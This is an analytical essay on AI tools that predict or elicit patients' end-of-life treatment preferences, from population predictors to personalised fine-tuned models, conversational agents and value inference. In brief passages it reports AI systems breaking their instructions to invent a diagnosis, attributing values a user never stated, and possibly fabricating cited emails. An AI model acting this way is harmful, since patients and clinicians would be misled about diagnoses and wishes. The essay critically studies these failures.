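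Robert Truog, a bioethicist who criticised the study in an editorial with Morrison, told Belanger that whether he would want resuscitation might depend on his prognosis, the cost and what his children thought. Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues (2025), in *Patient preference predictors revisited*, make a similar complaint about preference predictors in general. They report that no hospital had adopted one in the 18 years since the first proposal. They blame a design that copies advance directives by producing a few broad preferences for every setting. Their criticism applies more to the yes-or-no question than to statistical prediction. The survey behind a P3 could include separate questions about a sudden cardiac arrest in a healthy person and one in the last weeks of cancer, though it would need to be much larger.

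### Why the base rate matters

An accuracy of 70.6% has to be compared with the base rate, the share of all patients who would choose a given option, rather than with chance. Suppose 650 of 1,000 patients want resuscitation. A program that always predicts "yes" would be right for 65% of them without using any information about individual patients.

Two models could each be right for 706 of these patients and make very different mistakes. Model A is right for 600 of the 650 who want resuscitation but only 106 of the 350 who refuse. Model B is right for about 70.6% of each group:

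| Prediction | Right | Would wrongly withhold resuscitation | Would wrongly give it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 650 | 0 | 350 |
| Model A | 706 | 50 | 244 |
| Model B | 706 | 191 | 103 |

Model A would be wrong about most of the people who refuse life-saving treatment, and they are the ones who most need somebody to notice what they want. Model B would correctly identify many more of them, but doctors who followed its predictions would also let 191 people die who wanted treatment.

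Doctors already resuscitate when they don't know what the patient wants, as Moin explains to Belanger, so a model would change what happens mainly when it predicts refusal. Model A predicts refusal for 156 patients, and 50 of them, nearly a third, wanted resuscitation. If wrongly withholding it is more than about twice as bad as wrongly giving it, always predicting "yes" does less harm than Model A, although Model A is more accurate. (The exact point is 106 ÷ 50, or 2.12, because Model A spares 106 people unwanted resuscitation at the cost of 50 who die against their wishes.)

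The actual base rate in the Swiss survey was close to the one in the illustration. Analyses of the survey put the share who want resuscitation at 58.6% (*Older adults' medical preferences for the end of life*), 63.3% (Meier and colleagues) or 65.2% (*Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences*), depending on whom they include and how they weight the answers. The best model was right 70.6% of the time, a real but modest gain of between 5 and 12 percentage points over always guessing "yes". The partners were right about 58% of the time, no better than always guessing "yes", so beating them was easier than it sounds.

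Accuracy figures for relatives need the same scrutiny. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* asked 200 pairs of patients and surrogates about treatment for a stroke. In one scenario, the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment. Surrogates were right 96% of the time, but 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so always guessing "yes" would have been right 97.5% of the time. The surrogates identified only one of the five patients who would have refused.

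Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce. In this scenario, 97.5% of patients and 97.5% of surrogates said yes. If the surrogates' answers had been unrelated to the patients', they would still have matched (0.975 × 0.975) + (0.025 × 0.025), or about 95.1%, of the time. Kappa is the improvement over chance divided by the largest possible improvement:

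(0.96 − 0.951) ÷ (1 − 0.951) ≈ 0.18

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Surrogates were right 76.5% of the time across the four stroke scenarios, but kappa never rose above 0.18 and was slightly below zero in one scenario. These surrogates mostly knew what people in general would want, which is also the information a P3 uses.

### Whether group statistics are the wrong kind of evidence

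Even a very accurate P3 would face a philosophical objection. If Mr Doyle refused resuscitation, his reason might be that he wants to die at home, not that he is an 84-year-old man with a daughter. In *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence* (2018), Nathaniel Sharadin compares the P3 with a puzzle about courts. In a standard example, a bus injures someone, and the only evidence of who owns it is that one company runs 90% of the buses in town. Many people think a court should not hold the company liable on that evidence alone, even though the bus was probably the company's. Sharadin argues that anyone who finds this a serious problem in law should also worry about using a P3.

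Other critics object on grounds of autonomy. Refolo and colleagues report that these critics think treating preferences as statistically determined overlooks people's ability to form, revise and justify them by reasoning. Even Starke told Belanger that a prediction can be accurate without reflecting an autonomous choice, especially if it is based on demographic facts outside a person's control.

*Autonomy-based criticisms of the patient preference predictor* (2021), by E. J. Jardas, David Wasserman and David Wendler, responds to critics' demands that a way of deciding for patients should recognise their freedom to choose and that it should rely on evidence the patients themselves would consider relevant. It concludes that neither demand is a reason to reject a P3.

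The second demand is less plausible once we distinguish a person's reasons for a choice from other people's evidence about it. Mr Doyle's daughter may believe he would refuse a ventilator because she remembers the look on his face when he visited his brother, who was on one. That look is good evidence that he would refuse, even though it isn't his reason for refusing. Earp and colleagues make a related point about a grandfather who would want treatment withheld if he were in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery. His family can respect that wish without knowing why he holds it.

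The reply does not address another worry about group statistics. If Mr Doyle had held the opposite view about resuscitation, his age, sex and number of children would have been the same, so a prediction based on them would have been the same too, although his daughter's memories would probably have been different. A P3 that uses only demographic data will always be wrong about people who disagree with most of those who resemble them. If it planned baths, it would plan the same bath for Mrs Novak as for every other woman of her age and background.

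This is a good reason to prefer personal evidence, but only when it is reliable. The surrogates in the stroke study knew the patients personally but hardly ever detected an unusual preference. A carer with only weak personal evidence does better by combining it with the group figure than by using either alone.

Suppose 65% of people similar to Mr Doyle would accept resuscitation, which puts the odds that he would accept it at 1.86. His daughter then recalls him saying, when a neighbour died, that he never wanted "all that". If people who would refuse resuscitation are four times as likely to say such a thing as people who would accept it, his odds fall to 1.86 ÷ 4, or 0.46, a probability of 32%, and the prediction changes to refusal. If she remembers nothing relevant, the carer has only the 65% figure, which is weak evidence but better than a guess based on what the carer would want.

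People can also decide whether others should use this kind of evidence about them. Refolo and colleagues cite a survey in which 78.9% of 1,169 respondents wanted a predictor to play a part in decisions if an accident left them unable to decide, while 15.2% opposed it. Shalowitz and colleagues suggest letting people state in an advance directive whether they prefer a surrogate or a prediction, though replacing a surrogate with a prediction might require changes to the law. Asking permission answers much of the objection about autonomy, but most people never write a directive, so somebody would still have to choose a default for them.

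For *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, Howard and colleagues (2022) interviewed 26 people who had made decisions for someone else. Of these, 21 supported the idea of a predictor, but a common view was that surrogates should decide how to use it. The other five would not use one, even a more accurate one, because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests rather than what the patient would have chosen.

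### Minorities within a group

A predictor can work well for a group and badly for a minority inside it. Suppose 1,000 patients are alike in every characteristic that a P3 records. Of the 900 in the majority, 70% want resuscitation. The other 100 belong to a religious community, and only 20% of them want it. The P3 doesn't record religion, so it predicts "yes" for everyone. It is right for 630 of the majority and 20 of the minority, or 65% overall.

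If the P3 does record religion, it predicts "no" for the minority, and its accuracy for them rises from 20% to 80%. Overall accuracy rises only from 65% to 71%, so anyone who looked only at overall accuracy would miss most of the benefit. Researchers therefore need to report accuracy for each group separately, but they rarely do. Only six of the 68 studies in *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* mentioned fairness or ways to reduce bias.

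Recording more characteristics doesn't help if too few people in the survey share them. *Older adults' medical preferences for the end of life* had 1,037 German speakers in its Swiss sample but only 48 Italian speakers. If 60% of each group said they wanted resuscitation, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points for the German speakers and 14 for the Italian speakers, so the true figure for Italian speakers could be anywhere from 46% to 74%. Shalowitz and colleagues illustrate their method with a hypothetical 70-year-old Native American man who has a PhD, severe Alzheimer's disease and pneumonia. They imagine finding that 90% of highly educated Native American men over 50 would refuse antibiotics in his condition. Even a large national survey might include only a handful of such men.

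More data can also make predictions worse if it records something other than preferences. Ahmad (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making*, notes that medical records often leave out the preferences of marginalised patients. Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order, which Ahmad attributes to historical mistrust and to cultural differences in what people want. A model trained on these orders couldn't distinguish mistrust from preference. It might predict that a Black patient wants every possible treatment when the patient had only feared that doctors would give up too soon. Some of the surrogates Howard and colleagues interviewed feared the opposite, that hospitals would use predictions to deny people expensive care.

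Even a P3 that records religion will be wrong about people who don't share their faith's usual view. In the example, these are the 20 people in the religious community who want resuscitation. A relative might know that one of them quietly stopped believing years ago, but a patient without relatives has nobody to point this out.

Earp and colleagues find it hard to imagine anything better than a predictor for patients who have no surrogate, though they want institutional safeguards because these patients are so vulnerable. Moin draws the opposite conclusion in her interview with Belanger. Hospitals would most want predictions for these patients, but nobody can ever find out whether those predictions were right. A hospital could test a P3 on similar patients who can still speak, but it would have to assume that people who end up alone want the same things as people who don't.

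## Predicting a patient's choice from their own words and records

A P3 gives Mr Doyle the same prediction as any other man of his age and background, whatever he has said about dying. Suppose he has left twenty years of emails, hundreds of posts in a gardening group and a thick medical file. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) propose a personalised patient preference predictor (P4), a language model trained on such material to predict what he would choose.

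The paper's example is S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She left no advance directive, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A P3 might predict that most young women like her would refuse it, while a P4 trained on her own writing might predict that she would want it.

### How a P4 would work

1. Someone gathers the patient's words and records, ideally with permission that the patient gave while they had capacity. These could include emails, blog and social media posts, shopping and browsing histories, treatment decisions from medical records, and transcripts of conversations with doctors. The patient could also fill in questionnaires or choose between options in a game on their phone, and relatives could add what they know.
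2. Engineers fine-tune an existing language model on this text. They can make the model go through medical records more times than shopping history, which gives the records more influence. (Each pass through the data is called an epoch.)
3. When the patient loses capacity, a surrogate or clinician asks the model which treatment the patient would want. They can also ask how the patient would want the decision made, for instance how much say the family should have, and how strong and how certain these preferences are.
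4. The surrogate and clinicians consider the answer alongside everything else they know. Where the law lets relatives decide, they also decide what part the P4 should play.

Fine-tuning makes the model more likely to produce text like the patient's. Sharadin, who also criticised the P3, objects that this is a different task from predicting a medical choice, and Marchegiani (2026) discusses the objection in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*. A model could imitate Mr Doyle's writing perfectly and still be wrong about whether he would accept a ventilator.

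In a 2026 reply to their critics, Earp and colleagues say that a P4 should identify the treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, even if the patient would have chosen something else. Someone with a morbid fear of needles might refuse a drip even though they badly want the recovery it would bring. This is a sensible aim, but it makes a P4 harder to test. The usual test compares the P4's answer with what the person says, so a P4 that discounted the fear would score worse.

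In April 2026 Earp and colleagues were still building a P4 prototype and had not formally tested it. No test seems to have appeared by December. They describe the Swiss model as similar to a P4, but it learned from survey answers rather than people's own writing. The case for a P4 therefore rests on studies of related systems.

### Curated posts, consent and privacy

Several critics object that a P4 trained on social media would learn only what a person chose to show others. Mr Doyle, for example, posted cheerfully about dahlias but didn't mention the nights he spent in pain.

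Earp and colleagues reply that designers can use interviews, questionnaires and medical records instead. They also cite research suggesting that some people express themselves more honestly online than in person, and that these people post more often and more personally, which might let software identify them. They add that people can present themselves favourably in advance care planning too.

The best of these replies is to use other data, though many patients will have left little besides their posts. Someone who posts often and emotionally may be candid, but their posts may still reveal nothing about whether they would want a ventilator. Mr Doyle had no idea that a doctor might consult his gardening posts, whereas someone who fills in an advance directive at least knows what it is for.

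On privacy, Earp and colleagues argue that people have a right to share their own data, and that a hospital could run the model on its own computers so that no data leaves the building. Running it there would protect Mr Doyle's data from technology companies, but his family might still learn things from the model that he never told them. His inbox also contains messages from other people, such as a friend who wrote to him about her depression and has not agreed to let anyone train a model on what she wrote.

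Many patients will lose capacity before anyone asks for their consent. The 2024 proposal lists four options for these patients: asking the surrogate, using only public material, going ahead without consent, or not building a P4. It doesn't choose among them, but the 2026 reply says a P4 should at first require explicit consent, from the patient or a surrogate, for each type of data.

A patient who can give that consent can also say whether they want resuscitation. Mertes, another critic, argues that investing in advance directives would be simpler. Earp and colleagues answer that decades of promoting directives have had limited success. Two other commentators, Ballantyne and Style, suggest that the P4 could draft a directive while the patient still has capacity, and the patient could correct it. This may be better than either plan. Mr Doyle would have to read a page instead of writing one,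 and he could catch mistakes before anyone acted on them.

### What the 85% measures

Most of the evidence that a language model can stand in for a particular person comes from social science. In 2024, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* described simulations of 1,052 people. An AI interviewer talked to each person for about two hours, on subjects from childhood to politics, and a language model then read the transcript and answered a survey as that person. The simulations reproduced people's survey answers "85% as accurately as participants replicate their own answers two weeks later".

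The 85% is a ratio. The researchers divided the share of answers the simulations got right by the share that people repeated when they took the survey again. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, have since revised the study, using Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model. Their results for 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, show what such a ratio can hide:

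| How the answers were produced | Share right | Divided by people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 75% |
| Simulation from demographic data | 60.4% | 76% |
| Simulation from interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Simulation from interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| Same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Someone who knew nothing about a person could score 75% on the adjusted scale by always giving the most common answer. The interviews improved predictions by about ten percentage points over that baseline, but a score of 85% or 87% makes the improvement look much larger.

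The 85% figure measures the simulations' accuracy relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers, but both sides of the debate about P4s have read it as plain accuracy. Earp and colleagues write that accuracy of about 85% would be much better than most surrogates achieve, while Marchegiani cites a similar figure, 84%, and argues that a P4 would probably do worse. Relatives' 68% is a plain share of correct predictions. If people in the original study also repeated 79.5% of their answers, the simulations got about 68% right too (0.85 × 0.795). The two 68% figures still don't show equal skill, because many of the survey questions had more than two possible answers, while questions about treatment are often yes or no.

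More seriously for anyone who wants to predict decisions, the revised study found that detailed information about people's lives and attitudes did not help to predict what they did with money. Park and colleagues also had participants play five economic games for real money, making choices such as how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations that used both interviews and surveys were off by 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone was off by 0.28, and people's own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21.

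This somewhat supports Morrison's objection that what people say about an imagined illness is a poor guide to their real decisions. A questionnaire about resuscitation is much like the survey, but deciding with a doctor at the bedside may be more like the games, because the decision has consequences.

### Digital twins and the average person

Starke and Jox, who worked on the Swiss model, warned that a P4 might fall back on the most common view in the language model's original training data. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) found something like this in "digital twins", language models that imitate particular people. They gave each twin its person's answers to more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. They then gave 19 new studies to the people and their twins and compared the answers.

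They scored each answer by how close it came. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when its person answers 5 is out by a sixth of the scale, so it scores 0.833. The average scores were:

- random answers: 0.629
- language model with no information about the person: 0.734
- language model with demographic data only: 0.746
- full twin: 0.748

The twins were not significantly more accurate than the models given only demographic data. On average, a twin's answers differed less from those of the model with no personal information (0.175) than from those of the person it was imitating (0.252).

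The extra information did help the twins tell people apart. The average correlation between the twins' answers and people's own rose from 0.145 with demographic data to about 0.20, where 1 would be perfect. This can happen without better accuracy. Suppose two people rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. Demographic models answer 3 for both, and full twins answer 3 and 5. Every answer is out by one, but only the twins put the two people in the right order. The right order is useful to a researcher who wants to know who feels less in control, but a doctor treating Mr Doyle needs the right answer for him.

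Park and colleagues tested for the same problem and got a better result. Their simulations built from interviews and surveys matched the real person 73% of the time and a generic simulation, which had no personal information, 64% of the time. Simulations built from demographic data alone matched the person only 61% of the time and the generic simulation 75% of the time.

The newer model may explain part of the difference between the two studies. But Peng and colleagues mostly used GPT-4.1, and switching to GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro did not help, so the questions probably matter too. Many of their questions were new and covered subjects far from anything the twins had information about. Park and colleagues removed questions that overlapped with the ones they were testing, but a person's other answers about politics and religion are still good predictors of the tested answers. A P4 with only emails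 about gardening would be more like Peng and colleagues' twins.

Neither study fine-tuned a separate model for each person, as the P4 proposal requires. Earp and colleagues regard drift towards common views as a technical problem, since engineers can choose how much of the model to retrain and how many times to train it on the patient's data. They want to build a P4 and test it, which is reasonable provided they compare it with a model that has only demographic data. Otherwise they could mistake accurate predictions based on the average patient for evidence that the P4 had captured an individual's values.

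The twins also tended to answer factual questions perfectly, even when their human counterparts could not. Hardly any of the Swiss survey's respondents knew how rarely resuscitation works. A P4 trained on accurate survival figures might predict that Mr Doyle would refuse it, when he would say yes because he expected to recover. Its prediction might be closer to what he would want if he were informed, but nobody would have deliberately chosen to predict that instead.

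### ACPAgent

Unlike the studies of simulated people, *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025), a small study presented at the CHI conference in 2026, tried to predict people's choices about their own medical treatment. Fifteen people in Singapore, aged 41 to 68, trained a prototype called ACPAgent to decide about resuscitation for them. The prototype ran on GPT-4o. To train it, a program inserted each participant's preferences and their answers from the previous round into the model's instructions, without any fine-tuning.

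Participants first watched a video about advance care planning and read a sheet about resuscitation, including how few frail or very ill patients survive it. They selected the activities and goals of care that mattered to them, and rated from 1 to 10 how they would trade pain and cost against a longer life. They then imagined themselves in five situations:

- a treatable infection, with their cancer fairly well controlled;
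- incurable cancer, with one or two years to live and few symptoms;
- confinement to bed after a last round of chemotherapy;
- life in a nursing home, with money tight;
- a possible stroke, with weeks to live and relatives who disagree.

In each round, participants said whether they would want resuscitation, and then ACPAgent displayed its recommendation and reasons. Participants said whether they agreed with the recommendation, and could give feedback or change their preferences for the next round. They agreed in 65 of 75 cases (86.7%).

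The participants had read the agent's reasoning before they agreed with it, and from the second round on they had also had a chance to correct it. The 86.7% therefore measures how often they found a recommendation acceptable, not how often the agent predicted their choice.

The choices participants made beforehand are a better test, and the agent matched 56 of those 75, or 74.7%. In the other nine cases of agreement, the agent recommended the opposite of the participant's earlier choice, and the participant then accepted the recommendation. Predicting the most common choice in each situation for everyone would have matched 53 of the 75.

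After the first round, ACPAgent had the participant's previous choice in its instructions, and it recommended the same choice again in 57 of 60 cases. Participants changed their choice from one situation to the next 17 times, and the agent predicted only two of those changes. A program that just repeated the last choice would have been right 43 times out of 60, compared with 44 for the agent. The study therefore gives almost no evidence that ACPAgent could work out what a person's values required in a new situation.

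A model could also misstate a patient's values. In a worked example from Sim and colleagues, the user wants time with grandchildren and hopes to avoid pain and being a burden. The model's sample answer lists "preserving independence" among the user's key values, although the user never mentioned it.

The nine reversals are harder to interpret. One participant said the agent gave her words for what she was feeling, so some people may have understood their own priorities better after reading its reasons. Others may have deferred to a fluent explanation. To find out, researchers could ask some participants to reconsider without seeing a recommendation and count how many changed their answers. The same problem would arise if a P4 drafted Mr Doyle's advance directive, since he might approve a mistake because it was well written. But he could at least object to the draft, which he couldn't do if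 he were unconscious.

Participants disagreed about how much authority such an agent should have. One would have trusted it over a doctor, while another thought a decision about life support was too painful to leave to a machine. A third said his mother had wanted a quiet death, but in the panic of her last hours he told the doctor the wrong thing.

### When the record contains the answer

That son already knew what his mother wanted, and a reminder of her own words would probably have helped him more than a prediction. Marchegiani thinks this is true whenever a patient's record contains relevant evidence, and argues that P4s face a dilemma:

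1. Either the patient's record contains evidence of what they would want, or it doesn't.
2. If it does, people can examine the evidence directly, so the P4 is unnecessary.
3. If it doesn't, the P4 falls back on patterns from the general population, so it is unhelpful.

Marchegiani imagines a woman, Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash. If she survives on life support, she will have brain damage and complete paralysis. A month earlier, during a long online conversation with a close friend about a right-to-die case, she wrote that she could think of nothing worse than that patient's situation. A P4 might correctly predict that Alice would refuse life support. But her family would learn more from the message itself, because they could see that it was recent, serious and written to someone she trusted, details that fine-tuning usually loses.

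The loss matters more when the evidence conflicts. In another version of the case, Alice spent most of her life in a church that considers it a sin to withdraw life support from paralysed people, and she often said she agreed. Lately she has confided doubts to a friend but hidden them from her family because she fears their judgement. A model that learns from how often she expressed each view will probably repeat the older one. Giving private messages more weight wouldn't help, because she expressed both views in private messages.

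Earp and colleagues suggest that a personalized patient preference predictor (P4) could give reasons for its predictions, for example by citing an email from 1990 in which a man wrote that he would never want to live like a friend's father who had lost his speech. But a language model can invent an email. According to Marchegiani, no method can yet reliably trace a fine-tuned model's output back to a particular message, so someone would have to search the man's emails anyway.

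Marchegiani's alternative, the Patient Preference Retriever, would only search for relevant passages. It would use vector search, which represents each passage as a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists. If a clinician asked whether Alice would want life support with severe brain damage, the system would find the passages closest in meaning to the question and show them word for word under headings for and against, with dates and links to the originals. Her family and doctors would then decide what the passages meant.

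Sorting passages from a patient's records under headings for and against treatment is a better design than a fine-tuned model that gives only a verdict, but the system still has to interpret the passages to sort them. In Marchegiani's sample results, Alice's registration as an organ donor counts against treatment, and an email saying that her faith is a big part of who she is counts in favour. Neither passage settles what she would choose, because plenty of organ donors would want life support and a religious person might refuse it.

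Marchegiani accepts that the retriever is also worse for privacy than a P4. A P4's prediction might suggest an affair, while a retriever could show Alice's parents the messages. Someone bound by confidentiality could check the results first, although there may not be time in an emergency.

### When the record contains only clues

The other half of the dilemma is that when a patient's records include no clear statement, a P4 would still produce an answer, perhaps in the patient's own style. Marchegiani imagines one that says "Please keep me alive, I'm scared of dying". A family who recognised the voice could easily believe it, even if the model had learned the style from the patient but the content from other people.

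A model can combine many weak clues, even if a search would not present any of them as an answer. Suppose, as before, that 65% of people similar to Mr Doyle would accept resuscitation, which is odds of 1.86 to 1. His record shows that he turned down a hospital scan, moved his bed downstairs and asked his doctor about hospices. If each of these is 1.5 times as common among people who would refuse resuscitation as among those who would accept it, his odds of accepting fall to 1.86 ÷ (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5), or 0.55. This is a probability of about 35%, so the model would now predict that he would refuse.

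This calculation assumes the three clues are independent, but they may not be. If they all come from one wish to stay out of hospital, they are closer to a single clue, and the odds that he would accept fall only from 1.86 to 1.24 (1.86 ÷ 1.5). That is a probability of 55%, so the prediction is that he would accept. Counting the same wish three times would make a model's prediction overconfident, and his daughter couldn't detect the mistake from the answer alone.

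The interview study suggests that combining clues can improve predictions. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave some basis for inferring it for about four in ten. For instance, someone who mentions studying full time probably has no boss. If the stated answers were as easy to guess as the others, finding them all would have raised accuracy from 59.3% to about 63%. The simulations reached 69.4%, so more than half of the improvement probably came from inference rather than from retrieving stated answers.

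Marchegiani might answer that such inferences rely on patterns in the population, as a P3 does. Her example is a model that predicts someone would refuse life support because they order Chinese food and watch horror films. But Mr Doyle's daughter also relies on what she knows about people in general when she infers his wishes from the look on his face. A clue counts as personal evidence if it reflects something the patient values, and Mr Doyle's refusal of a scan reflects his values much better than his taste in food does. The dilemma therefore leaves out the many cases in which the record doesn't include the patient's choice but does include evidence about it.

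For about half the questions, though, the two-hour interviews contained neither an answer nor a basis for inferring one. Marchegiani is right that in those cases the model has to rely on what it has learned about other people. A safer system would retrieve the relevant passages, use a language model to suggest what they imply, and show both to the surrogate. If it found no relevant passages, it would report this and label any prediction as a guess based on similar people.

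It would have to do that often in everyday care, because few people write emails about how they like to wash. A carer will learn more by asking Mrs Novak while she can still answer.

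## Learning values by asking and by watching

Some doctors doubt that a machine can usefully ask Mrs Novak what she values. In July 2026 the Los Angeles Times published an argument by James Weinstein, a surgeon who also leads health work at Microsoft, and Ogan Gurel, a physician who researches AI and patient decision-making. They say that for many common conditions the medical evidence favours no single treatment, so the right choice depends on the patient's answer to "What matters most to you?" They think AI cannot address that question.

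In one example, an AI symptom checker flagged a retired teacher's abnormal heart rhythm and favoured an invasive procedure. In conversation, the doctors learned that the teacher mainly wanted to avoid a long recovery and stay well enough to visit grandchildren. Medication and monitoring suited those goals better.

But the doctors also learned about the grandchildren only by talking with the patient. The example is good evidence against a symptom checker that recommends a procedure without asking about the patient's life, but much weaker evidence that no machine could ask about it.

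### An agent that asks what matters most

Rahman, Cheriyan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Feasibility and Acceptability of AI-Mediated Serious Illness Conversations*, tested ED GOAL-AI, a voice agent for older people in a hospital emergency department that asks them nearly the same question. Doctors there often have to choose between aggressive treatment and comfort without knowing what the patient wants. Only 37% of seriously ill older adults report having discussed their goals with a doctor, and those discussions happen on average 33 days before death.

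The agent asks about five things:

- what a good day looks like for the patient;
- how the patient understands their medical problems;
- what matters most to them in future medical care;
- whether they have told the people closest to them what care they would accept if they got sicker;
- what would be most important to them if time became short.

It acknowledges each answer before moving on and can ask up to two follow-up questions if an answer is short or unclear. Its instructions forbid it to offer a diagnosis, a prognosis or treatment advice.

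Rahman and colleagues built it by fine-tuning Qwen2.5 7B, a small, openly available language model. They wanted a model they could run locally because the conversations are sensitive. They generated 500 synthetic conversations from transcripts of real ones, and clinical researchers checked them. This training taught the model how such a conversation usually goes, including how to respond to someone in distress, but nothing about the particular patients it would meet, so it had to learn their values from their answers.

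Of the 55 patients, 49 completed the conversation and 46 found the agent acceptable. Their average age was 74, and the conversations lasted about four and a half minutes. On a five-point scale of how heard and understood they felt, patients gave the agent 4.25 and their doctors 4.49. The difference was not statistically significant (p = .129), but with so few patients, the true gap could still be about half a point in the doctors' favour.

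The agent made one serious mistake when it broke its instructions and invented a diagnostic statement. According to Northeastern Global News' *This AI voice assistant could help critically ill patients in end-of-life care* (2026), the researchers had to end that conversation. Two other conversations failed because the agent kept repeating a question, and one failed because of an audio fault. Rahman and colleagues traced the technical failures to a fault in how the model stored the earlier part of a conversation. They fixed it after 23 patients and saw no more failures in the other 32. That is encouraging, but the true failure rate could still be as high as 9%, given only 32 conversations.

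The agent also misjudged how to respond when patients cried. In several early conversations it told them "I completely understand". Clinicians learn to avoid this phrase because it claims an experience they haven't shared. They learn to say something like "I can only imagine" instead.

These results concern whether patients could use the agent and how they felt about it. Nobody measured whether the values it drew out were the patients' real priorities. A patient could feel heard even if the agent recorded "wants to live as long as possible" when she had said she wanted to live until her granddaughter's wedding. Researchers could check by having a palliative care doctor interview the same patients the next day and comparing the two records. They could also show patients a summary containing one deliberate mistake. If many patients approved it anyway, their approval of the other summaries would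 be weak evidence that those summaries were accurate.

No later trial of ED GOAL-AI seems to have appeared by December 2026, and studies of similar tools have left the same gap. *PreCare* (Hsu, Chou and colleagues, 2025) describes a website with three AI assistants for advance care planning. In a comparison with 12 people, the assistants helped participants explore their values better, and 92% preferred them to the existing online process. But people may explore their values more fully without the website recording them correctly. Wang, Chu and colleagues (August 2026) published *Messaging and Chatbot-Assisted Nursing Consultation (ChatACP) to Empower Family Members*, a plan for a pilot study with relatives of nursing-home residents. They chose relatives because older people in Chinese culture often leave such decisions to their adult children. Even a successful chatbot might therefore learn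 the family's values more than the resident's.

Companies have not waited for better evidence. Koda advertises a voice agent called Ella that discusses goals of care by phone, day or night, enters patients' preferences directly into their records, and passes harder conversations to a human. An error by such an agent would go straight into the document that a doctor consults in an emergency. The National Academies' *Webinar Series* (2026), scheduled for October, listed protecting accuracy, trust and follow-through among the duties of health systems that offer AI tools to patients, and treated how to do so as an open question.

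ED GOAL-AI therefore refutes the claim that AI can't ask patients about their values. Weinstein and Gurel could reply that asking is the easy part, and that a machine still can't understand what an answer means to the patient or apply it to a treatment decision. The study doesn't test either ability.

### Inferring a value from behaviour

A carer can't ask about everything, and some patients can't answer. But patients make choices all day, and a carer who is already in the room can learn from them. Bayes' rule gives a standard way to do this:

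P(v | choices) ∝ P(v) × P(choice 1 | v) × P(choice 2 | v) × …

v is a possible explanation of the patient's behaviour, such as a value. P(v) is how probable the carer thought v was beforehand. Each other term is the probability that a person with that value would make the choice the carer saw. The carer calculates this product for every explanation it is considering, then scales the results so they add to 1.

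Suppose Mrs Novak refuses help with dressing on three mornings out of four. The carer starts with a probability of 0.5 that she values independence and 0.5 that she values comfort. On any given morning, she would refuse with probability 0.7 if she values independence and 0.3 if she values comfort. The probability of her four responses is therefore 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3, or about 0.103, if she values independence, and 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7, or about 0.019, if she values comfort. Given those responses, the probability that she values independence is 0.103 ÷ (0.103 + 0.019), or about 0.84.

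Then a nurse mentions that Mrs Novak has a bad shoulder. Perhaps she refuses because being touched hurts, which would also make her refuse with probability 0.7. If the carer treats all three explanations as equally likely at the start, the same four mornings lead to a different conclusion:

| Explanation | Fit with the four mornings | Probability with two explanations | Probability with three |
|---|---|---|---|
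| Values independence | 0.103 | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| Values comfort | 0.019 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Touch hurts | 0.103 | not considered | 0.46 |

The carer was 84% sure only because it had left out a possible explanation for what she did. Her behaviour would not have revealed the omission, since the explanation that she valued independence was a good fit for the four mornings.

More of the same evidence wouldn't show which explanation is right. After forty mornings with thirty refusals, the carer could rule out comfort, but would give independence and pain a 50% chance each. These two explanations call for different care. If Mrs Novak wants to manage by herself, the carer should hand her a dressing stick and step back, but if her shoulder hurts, she needs treatment for it and might then welcome help.

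So the carer has to ask. Suppose the patient would say "yes, it hurts" with probability 0.9 if pain were the reason and 0.1 otherwise. A single "yes" then raises the probability of pain from 0.46 to 0.88. The carer could also test this by giving her a painkiller before dressing and seeing whether she still refuses, but that would take several mornings and a dose of medicine she may not need.

### What behaviour cannot settle

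The example took for granted that someone who values independence refuses help 70% of the time. In practice, a carer has to get such figures from a theory of how people turn values into choices. Researchers call the general task inverse reinforcement learning. It means working out what someone is trying to achieve from what they do. A common assumption is that people are "noisily rational", so that they usually choose what they value more but sometimes slip. For a choice between two options, the formula is:

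P(refuse) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−βd))

Here d is how much more the person values refusing than accepting, and β is how reliably they act on the difference. The formula gives 0.7 whenever β × d is about 0.85. That could describe a woman who cares a little about independence and acts on it reliably (d = 0.85, β = 1), or one who cares ten times as much but is often too tired or confused to insist (d = 8.5, β = 0.1). They refuse equally often, but the second woman loses far more each time someone dresses her.

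Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a much more general version of this problem. They describe a person as a combination of a reward function, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour. They showed that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner makes the two fit. At least three accounts of Mrs Novak therefore predict exactly the same mornings:

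- She values dressing herself, and acts to get what she values.
- She values being dressed by someone else, and always acts against her own values.
- She doesn't care who dresses her, and refuses out of fixed habit.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so neither more data nor a more powerful model would solve the problem.

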